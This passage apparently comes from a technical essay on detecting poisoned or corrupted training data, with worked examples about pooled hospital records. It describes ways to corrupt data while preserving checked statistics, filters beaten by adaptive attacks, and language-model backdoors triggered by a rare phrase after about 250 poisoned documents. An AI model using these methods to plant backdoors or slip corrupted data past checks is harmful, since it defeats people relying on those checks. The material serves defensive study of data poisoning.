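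*Findings and recommendations from a root cause analysis of a clinical trial* (Hamidi, Abbaas and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical swap of drug and placebo capsules. The manufacturer used the letter A for the placebo, while the trial's statistician used it for the drug, so patients on capsules received the opposite of what the records showed. About six months into the trial, a project officer noticed high blood levels of NAD+ in the placebo group at one site. The drug is a precursor of NAD+, so the levels should have been high in the other group. Hamidi and colleagues say nothing else could have revealed the error during the study. To notice it, the officer needed both a joint statistic, NAD+ level by treatment group, and knowledge of what the drug does.

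A known biological relation can expose such errors across many datasets. Toker, Feng and Pavlidis (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, compared the recorded sex of 4,160 tissue samples with the activity of three genes that differ between the sexes. They found contradictions in 32 of 70 datasets, although only 2 percent of the samples were affected. A larger follow-up, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, estimated that 52 percent of human studies contain at least one wrong sex label.

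For 13 of the affected studies, the publications gave only the number of men and women in each group. In ten of these, the numbers matched the public data file, even though some of the labels were inconsistent with the genes. A comparison with declared counts would have passed all ten. Toker and colleagues point out that the gene test would also miss an exchange of samples between two women, because the recorded sex would still be right for both.

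### Associative poisoning

A poisoner can use the same freedom deliberately. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, rank attacks by what a simple detector would need to know about the clean data to notice them:

| Level | What the attack changes | What the detector must know, for *M* fields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of records | One total |
| 1 | The distribution of a single field | *M* marginal distributions |
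| 2 | The relation between two fields, but neither field's distribution | A joint table for each of *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs |

Their attack is at level 2. It adds an amount *ε* to the shares *P*₁₁ and *P*₀₀ and subtracts *ε* from *P*₁₀ and *P*₀₁. The proof that this preserves the marginals takes one line. The share of records with the first property is *P*₁₁ + *P*₁₀, which becomes (*P*₁₁ + *ε*) + (*P*₁₀ − *ε*), and the two changes cancel. The same happens for the second property. A negative *ε* weakens a positive relation, and the relation disappears completely when

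*ε* = *P*₁₀*P*₀₁ − *P*₁₁*P*₀₀

For the treatment table this gives 0.15² − 0.35² = −0.1, or 1,000 of the 10,000 patients in each cell, as above.

Mohus and colleagues tested whether image generators learn the altered relation. They replaced photographs in a training set with others that had the desired combination of features, for example adding men with high cheekbones and removing men without them. For each setting they trained ten generators on clean data and ten on altered data, and used automatic classifiers to label the generated images. The table shows the average correlation between the two features:

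| Features | Generator | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Olive oil, eggs (food photographs) | Diffusion-GAN | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Vanilla, baking soda (food photographs) | Diffusion-GAN | 0.00 | 0.28 |

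All six changes were statistically significant, but some required altering much of the data. For cheekbones and sex, the researchers replaced 58 percent of the training images. Based on the shares they report, this raised the correlation in the training set to about 0.9, and the generators reproduced only part of it. In a separate experiment with open mouths and lipstick, the effect was not significant when the attacker controlled 5 percent of the data, but it was significant at 10 percent and above. Hospital C supplies 10 percent of the pooled rows, though a model that predicts readmissions may respond differently from an image generator.

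None of the features became significantly more or less common in the generated images. This is weaker evidence of stealth than the proof, because the generators varied widely. In one setting, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6 to 51 percent across the twenty generators, so only a large shift would have been significant. A standard image-quality score got significantly worse in two of the six settings and significantly better in one. Mohus and colleagues argue that a real victim would have no clean generators for comparison.

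For numeric fields, the attack exchanges values between records. If patients *i* and *j* have ages *x* and creatinine values *y*, exchanging their creatinine values changes the covariance, the numerator of the correlation, by

(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)(*yⱼ* − *yᵢ*) / *n*

Both columns keep the same values, so their means and variances can't change. But in the experiments, this version was much less reliable. The researchers tried to strengthen or weaken the correlations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image. Only one of six attempts on Diffusion-GAN significantly changed the correlation, and an attempt to strengthen a correlation on DDPM-IP weakened it.

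Mohus and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a victim to know the joint tables of all pairs. That is too pessimistic for the hospitals, whose eight fields form only 28 pairs, but more convincing for photographs, where an attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled. As a defence, they suggest measuring the association of every labelled pair and investigating the most extreme ones, if possible with a small trusted dataset or an expert's help. Without the dataset or the expert, this would probably miss the corrupted treatment table, because its correlation of zero is the same as that of two unrelated fields.

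### Pictures with the same averages

The best-known illustration for numeric data is the Datasaurus, a set of 142 points that forms a picture of a dinosaur when plotted. In *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017) turned it into a dozen other shapes, including a star and a circle. All the shapes, including the dinosaur, have the same x and y means (54.26 and 47.83), standard deviations (16.76 and 26.93) and correlation (−0.06) to two decimal places. *Persistence Norms and the Datasaurus* (2023) adds a cloud of random points with the same five statistics, so these statistics cannot distinguish a drawing from noise.

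The idea goes back to 1973, when the statistician Francis Anscombe published four sets of eleven points with matching means, standard deviations and correlations. One set is a loose line, one is a curve, and one is a straight line with a single outlier. In the fourth, ten points have the same x-value and a single distant point produces the whole correlation.

Nobody knows how Anscombe found these sets, but Matejka and Fitzmaurice give a general method for making them. At each step, a program moves a few points slightly, usually keeping moves that bring them closer to the target shape, and rejects any result that changes a protected statistic at the second decimal place. In an example with 182 points, 200,000 steps took about ten minutes on a laptop. The user can choose which statistics to protect, and in another example the sets share medians, interquartile ranges and rank correlations instead.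 Adding a few more summary statistics to a declaration therefore makes the search harder but not impossible.

One published example keeps the overall correlation between two fields at +0.81 while making the correlation negative within each of several groups. A cross-check of those two fields alone would miss the change, which the program can detect only if it also uses each point's group.

### When every pair agrees

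With yes-or-no fields, one can make every single-field and two-field table match exactly. Suppose half of 10,000 patients receive drug X and, independently, half receive drug Y. Patients recover if they receive exactly one of the two:

| Drug X | Drug Y | Patients | True outcome | Inverted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2,500 | Not recovered | Recovered |
| No | Yes | 2,500 | Recovered | Not recovered |
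| Yes | No | 2,500 | Recovered | Not recovered |
| Yes | Yes | 2,500 | Not recovered | Recovered |

This rule is called exclusive-or. Inverting every outcome makes all 10,000 labels wrong, but the recorded recovery rate is still 50% overall, among patients who took X, among those who did not, and likewise for Y. Every two-field table still has 2,500 patients in each cell. A model trained on the inverted data would recommend both drugs or neither, which is always wrong.

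Outcomes rarely follow such a perfect rule, but milder versions fit ordinary data. Suppose C's 10,000 patients include 2,500 in each of four groups, and 325 in each group returned within thirty days. Someone changes the last column in 100 rows of each group:

| Group | Returns before | Returns after |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 325 | 225 |
| Women under 65 | 325 | 425 |
| Men 65 and over | 325 | 425 |
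| Women 65 and over | 325 | 225 |

The return rate is still 13 percent for men, women, younger patients and older patients. But the model now learns that older women return less often than older men (9 percent against 17), when their true rates are the same.

The same trick works for any number of fields. Splitting the patients by *k* yes-or-no fields gives cells that are even or odd according to their number of "yes" answers. Moving the same number of patients from each odd cell to a different even cell leaves every table of *k* − 1 or fewer fields unchanged, because each entry in such a table combines equal numbers of odd and even cells. A corruption involving *k* fields can therefore pass any check that compares at most *k* − 1 fields at once, provided the odd cells contain enough patients.

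A poisoner can also confine the changes to the relationship between one pair of fields. Mohus and colleagues show that if the poisoner makes the changes only among records that agree on every field outside the pair, all the other two-field tables stay the same. A program that tests only some pairs can then detect the changes only if it tests that one. They did not try this on images because the groups of matching records would have been too small to supply replacements.

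### The cost of declaring more statistics

An obvious reply is to compare more statistics. With twenty yes-or-no fields, the number of tables grows quickly:

| Fields compared together | Tables | Cells in all tables | Average rows per cell, for 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 190 | 760 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 9,120 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 189 million | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

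Checking pairs and triples takes little computation. Counting all the triples in C's 10,000 rows takes 11.4 million additions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The hospitals should therefore test at least the pairs that involve the outcome, and the triples that matter medically.

Declaring all 1,048,576 counts would specify the whole table except the order of its rows, and a 64-digit hash serves the same purpose. Both the counts and the hash are useful only if they come from a sound table or an outside source.

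Publishing the extra figures can also weaken privacy. In the earlier example of a noisy declaration, a single count needed noise of scale 10. Each patient appears once in every table, so publishing all the triples with the same protection would require noise of scale 11,400 on each count, which is more than the number of patients in C's table.

A comparison with outside data also has to allow for chance. In the example with age and sex, the return rate among older women fell by four percentage points. With 2,500 patients, the standard error is about 0.67 points, so the change is almost six standard errors if the true rate is known exactly. Dividing a 5 percent false-alarm rate among all 9,120 cells of the triples raises the critical value to about 4.4 standard errors, which the change still exceeds. If someone altered 50 rows in each group instead of 100, the change would be about three standard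 errors and would probably go undetected.

With all twenty fields together, at least 99 percent of the cells are empty. Most patients fall in cells where the expected count under the reference is far below one, so finding a patient there is little evidence of corruption. A common rule of thumb for the chi-squared test is to have at least five expected rows per cell. With 10,000 rows, that allows at most 2,000 cells, or about ten yes-or-no fields, even if the patients are spread evenly.

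### Tests chosen after the data are fixed

The program can also draw the tests at random after the contributors have committed to their tables. How much this helps depends on what it draws. If it picks 50 of the 1,140 triples at random, it has only a 4.4 percent chance of including the one triple that C altered.

A random sketch like the one in HOLMES does better because it combines all the cells. In the example with two drugs, inverting the outcomes empties four of the eight cells and puts 2,500 patients in each of the other four. The differences from the expected counts cancel for 70 of the 256 possible choices of random signs, or 27 percent. With ten independent sets of signs, the chance that the differences cancel every time is about two in a million.

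However, the sketch needs an expected count for each combination. If the program takes these counts from C's declaration, the inverted table matches whichever signs the program draws. If it takes them from hospitals A and B, it must tolerate honest differences between hospitals, and C can hide a corruption within that tolerance. Random tests prevent C from preparing for a particular test, but the program still needs a separate source for the correct counts.

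Genuine samples from C's patient population could supply it, but many would be needed. Twenty yes-or-no fields have about a million combinations, and verifying uniformity over *k* combinations takes on the order of √*k* samples, which is already about a thousand here. Canonne and colleagues call it deeply unrealistic in many settings to expect a data buyer to have that many samples from the seller's source.

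Checking a relation takes fewer records when the relation is already known from outside the data. In the trial with exchanged capsules, the error came to light when only 28 patients had enrolled, because the drug's effect on NAD+ was known in advance. Yelland, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *When randomisation goes horribly wrong*, advise trials to record, where possible, an outcome that must differ clearly between the groups, such as iron stores in a trial of iron supplements. For data from pumps and tanks, physical laws provide such relations.

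Where no such relation exists, an audit of C's archive needs no reference distribution. In the example with age and sex, 400 of C's 10,000 rows have a wrong outcome, so looking up 75 random patients would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one error.

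## Poisoned records that pass as valid data

An audit of 75 patients is enough in that example because 4 percent of the rows are wrong. Someone who wants to teach a model a single hidden behaviour may need to corrupt a far smaller share. If 250 records in ten million are bad, an auditor would have to inspect about 120,000 random records for a 95 percent chance of including a bad one, and would still have to recognise it.

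### Poison by count and by share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

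The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The result was about the same even though the largest model's share was more than twenty times smaller.

The three companies with support conversations would be fine-tuning an existing model, and the pattern was similar for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so the companies would be unlikely to find such a backdoor by asking ordinary questions.

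Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that making a model write gibberish is different from making it leak data, and that frontier models are much larger than any in the study. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

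*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) supports part of the result. Its attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers did not have the budget to test production-size models.

Other experiments found that poisoning had more effect when it made up a larger share of the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model preferred the poisoner's favoured answer. A model with 65 million parameters preferred it 55.3 percent of the time after training on clean text, 58.3 percent when 0.001 percent of the tokens were poisoned, and 73.9 percent when 0.1 percent were. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, then removed much of the effect. About 40 percent of it remained in the small model, and less than 15 percent remained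 in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

Clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on poisoned examples showed the unwanted behaviour at most 2 percent of the time, and adding suitable clean data made the behaviour stronger. When the only clean data were general instructions, the behaviour did not appear at all. The near-constant count of poisoned examples therefore applies to some behaviours and is not a general rule, but contributors still can't rely on a large pool to make a partner's poison harmless.

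Damage to a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the training text and measured the relative increase Δ in the model's perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fitted a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* *ε*ᵃ

*C* and *a* are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and the stage of training. If the pool grows while the number of poisoned records stays fixed, *ε* and the general damage both shrink, but a backdoor may work as well as before. Good overall quality is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

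### 250 records in ten million

Suppose a check computes an average of values between 0 and 1, such as the share of conversations that mention a refund. By the limit derived for range checks, replacing 250 of ten million records moves that average by at most

250 / 10,000,000 = 0.000025

The standard error of the average is largest when half the values are 0 and half are 1:

0.5 / √10,000,000 ≈ 0.00016

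The poison therefore shifts such an average by at most about a sixth of its standard error. Even if the reference mean were known exactly, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would have a detection limit of about 2,600 poisoned records.

For *N* records, the largest possible shift divided by the standard error is 500/√*N*. This ratio is 1.6 for 100,000 records, 0.16 for ten million and 0.016 for a billion, so a fixed number of bad records is harder to detect with such a test in a larger pool.

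The test works much better on rare phrases. If a phrase normally appears in one record in a million, the expected count is about ten, and a count of 260 would be 79 standard errors too high. But the program needs a specific phrase to count. A large text collection contains millions of phrases, and many suddenly become common for innocent reasons, such as a product launch.

An exact declaration made from the clean data would still expose the change, because the file's hash would no longer match. It would not expose the change if the contributor poisoned the data before computing the declaration.

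### Outlier filters and human inspectors

Programs can also look for records that differ from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters on simple linear classifiers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each filter removed the most unusual 5 percent of each class before training. The researchers added poisoned records designed to pass all five filters, up to 3 percent of the number of clean records.

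| Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in Enron emails | 3% | 24% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs or fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten ones or sevens | under 1% | barely changed |

Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same defences. How well a filter stops known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop someone who has studied it. The attacker in the experiment knew the clean data and the test data as well as the filters, which made the attack easier. In a joint run, a contributor knows the filters but can't see its partners' records.

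These models are tiny by current standards. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned much larger language models and report a poison that survived all eleven data-level defences they tried, including one in which another model rewrote every sample. However, they found that its success depended on the share of samples that were poisoned, not their number.

Having people read the data might not help much either. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed more than 86 percent of the poisoned examples that had kept their correct labels.

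### Planted patterns and natural ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that part of the difficulty is a matter of principle. Their argument has three steps:

1. A backdoor works because some training examples combine a pattern with a label, and the model learns to connect the two.
2. Honest data contain such combinations as well. Models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, may answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else, although nobody planted that connection.
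3. The same dataset could therefore come from an honest collector or from a poisoner. A detector that has only the dataset, and no assumptions about how such data normally look, can't tell which.

To show how close the two cases can be, the researchers made a working backdoor triggered by an ordinary hat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and all correctly labeled.

The second step is convincing for hats and tennis balls but weaker for other patterns. People do photograph cats in hats, but honest collectors rarely gather 250 documents in which the same odd phrase comes just before gibberish. An honest source could produce such a collection, but a dishonest one is far more likely to. A detector can use that difference only if it has some knowledge of honest data, which fits Khaddaj and colleagues' conclusion that every defence depends on assumptions.

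The third step assumes that the detector has only the dataset. It does not apply when the detector also has outside evidence, such as a declaration made before an intrusion.

Whether someone planted the pattern matters to the contributors, because they might exclude a partner for planting it but not for owning unusual photographs. It may not matter to an engineer, who may want to find every connection of this kind because a model that relies on tennis balls is unreliable either way.

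### Assumptions that restore detection

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and describe how each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in a neural network's internal representation | The poisoner knows the defence and makes them blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
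| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Every pattern the model needs occurs in more examples than a poisoner can alter | The model also has to learn rare cases |

The last row is a serious problem for the hospitals, whose model should also work for patients with uncommon diseases.

As an alternative, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score on examples with a given pattern when *k* other such examples were in the training set. The pattern's strength is the effect of one more example:

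*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

They tested this on small photographs in eight settings. The assumption held at first in seven. In the eighth, so many examples were poisoned that one more made no difference, and they had to estimate the strength from smaller samples. Removing the most suspicious examples raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 11–76 percent to 83–85 percent and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, based on the third assumption in the table, did slightly better in six settings, but in one it restored accuracy only to 71 percent.

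Estimating pattern strength required training 100,000 models per setting, so this check takes a lot of compute. The method also removed a fixed tenth of the data in most settings. A clean dataset has a strongest pattern too, so the method would delete a tenth of its genuine examples.

The filter in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) needs no such training. It looks for repetition and mismatches across a collection of images with text, on the assumption that poisoned examples must repeat some pattern often enough to influence the model. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed on average 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. It failed against some attacks designed to avoid it, and it also removed data from collections that had no poison.

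If those average rates held for 250 poisoned records in ten million, the filter would remove 246 of them along with about 540,000 clean records. The contributors might accept that loss of data, but only about one in 2,200 removed records would be poisoned, so they could not treat a removed record as evidence against the partner that supplied it.

Poisoned records are considerably easier to detect with the help of a few records that an expert has already judged. Han and colleagues gave their method a small set of images, some confirmed as clean and some as poisoned. In tests of attacks without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images each time and discarded less than 2 percent of the data. The expert's judgments have to be correct. Han and colleagues cite a detector that did worse than chance when one of its 100 supposedly clean images was poisoned. In a sealed run, an outside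 auditor would have to supply the confirmed examples.

### Consistent mistakes and invented patients

A pattern can mislead a model without anyone intending it. Suppose hospital B counts planned returns for chemotherapy as readmissions, while A and C do not. Nearly every chemotherapy patient then has a 1 in the last column at B and a 0 at the other two. All the rows are valid and B's declaration matches its table, but the diagnosis code acts like a trigger. If the three hospitals treat equal numbers of these patients, the joint model gives each such patient a risk of about 30 percent, which is wrong under both definitions.

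Consistent mistakes do more harm than scattered ones. If 1 percent of labels are wrong at random, about 99 percent of the labels in any large group of patients are still right, and the model can learn from that majority. But if all the mistakes fall in one small group, they can outnumber the correct labels there.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) proves a result of this kind for training that picks the rule with the fewest errors on the data. Corrupting slightly more than *ε*/2 of the examples can be enough to prevent an error rate below *ε*. Suppose the hospitals want fewer than 2 percent wrong predictions, and one diagnosis accounts for 2 percent of patients. If just over half of those patients have the wrong label, only about 1 percent of all labels are wrong, but the best-fitting rule can get the whole group wrong. The theorem is about deliberate poisoning,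 but the same wrong labels have the same effect on training when they are accidental.

Invented patients can be harder still to detect. Hospital C could fit a statistical model to real records and draw new rows from it, all of them distinct. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the distributions of one real row and one invented row. For *n* independent rows, every possible test satisfies

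chance of rejecting invented rows ≤ chance of rejecting real rows + *nd*

If the distributions are identical, *d* is zero, and any test that rejects 1 percent of real tables rejects at most 1 percent of invented ones. With 10,000 rows and *d* = 0.00001, an invented table's chance of rejection is at most ten percentage points higher than a real table's. These limits apply to tests of averages, tests of joint statistics and randomized tests.

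Invented rows can do harm even when they follow the true distribution closely, because C can only learn that distribution from real data. Suppose C has 500 genuine patients and draws 9,500 more from a model of those 500. The standard error of its return rate appears to be 0.34 percentage points, the value for 10,000 real patients, but is really about 1.5 points. If two of the 500 had a rare disease and both returned, the invented rows would contain about 38 more such patients, all of whom returned, and the joint model would give the two real cases the weight of about 40.

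### Limits on the worst damage

Defenders can reply that they don't need to recognise poison if the permitted values limit the harm it can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this idea to bound the damage from any attack, including unknown ones.

Their bound uses the loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits a record and is never negative. Suppose there are *n* clean records and *εn* poisoned ones, and a filter admits only records within fixed limits. Let *θ̂* be the model trained on everything, and *θ* any other model of the same type. Then

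clean loss of *θ̂* ≤ clean loss of *θ* + *ε* × (largest loss of *θ* on any permitted record)

The clean loss is an average over the *n* clean records. The proof compares total losses on clean and poisoned records together, divided by *n*. Training picks the model with the lowest total, so the total for *θ̂* is no higher than the total for *θ*. The total for *θ* is at most the right-hand side, because no poisoned record's loss can exceed the largest permitted loss. The clean loss of *θ̂* is no higher than its total, because poisoned records can't have negative loss.

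Suppose some model has a clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.5 on any permitted record. If the poisoned records number a tenth of the clean ones, the trained model's clean loss is at most 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.08. Without limits on the values, the largest loss could be infinite, which would make the bound useless. The bound applies to new data only if the clean training data resemble the new data and the filter removes few important clean records.

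Steinhardt and colleagues calculated bounds for a filter that knows the true centre of each class and removes records far from it. With 30 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, they certified an error rate of at most 7 percent on handwritten ones and sevens, and 10 percent on dogs and fish. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4 percent on either dataset. On film reviews, however, only 3 poisoned records per 100 raised the error from 12 to 23 percent despite the filter. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker has many more ways to poison records while staying within the filter's limits.

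The filter was also much weaker when it estimated the class centres from the poisoned data. With up to 5 poisoned records per 100, the researchers could still certify both image sets. At 30 per 100, attacks shifted the estimated centres, and the error reached 40 percent on the digits and 22 percent on dogs and fish. This is a good reason for the hospitals to fix their bounds in advance instead of computing them from the pooled tables.

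The hospitals could apply the method if their readmission model were a logistic regression, a simple linear model that the bound covers. They would run it on public hospital data while choosing their rules, because calculating the bound requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing a deployed model.

The bound is not valid for neural networks, including current language models, because the calculation requires a convex loss (one with no separate valleys in which training can get stuck), and theirs is not convex. Even a valid bound of this type would miss most backdoors, because it limits the average error on ordinary data. If the trigger never occurs in that data, a model can have a very low average error and still produce the attacker's intended output whenever the trigger appears.

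Khaddaj and colleagues describe another kind of guarantee that can cover backdoors. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among the models. Each added record affects only one model, so 250 poisoned records can change at most 250 votes. If the winning answer leads by more than 500 votes, the poisoned records can't have changed the result. A lead that large requires more than 500 models, so each would train on fewer than 20,000 of ten million records. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods can certify protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping competitive accuracy.
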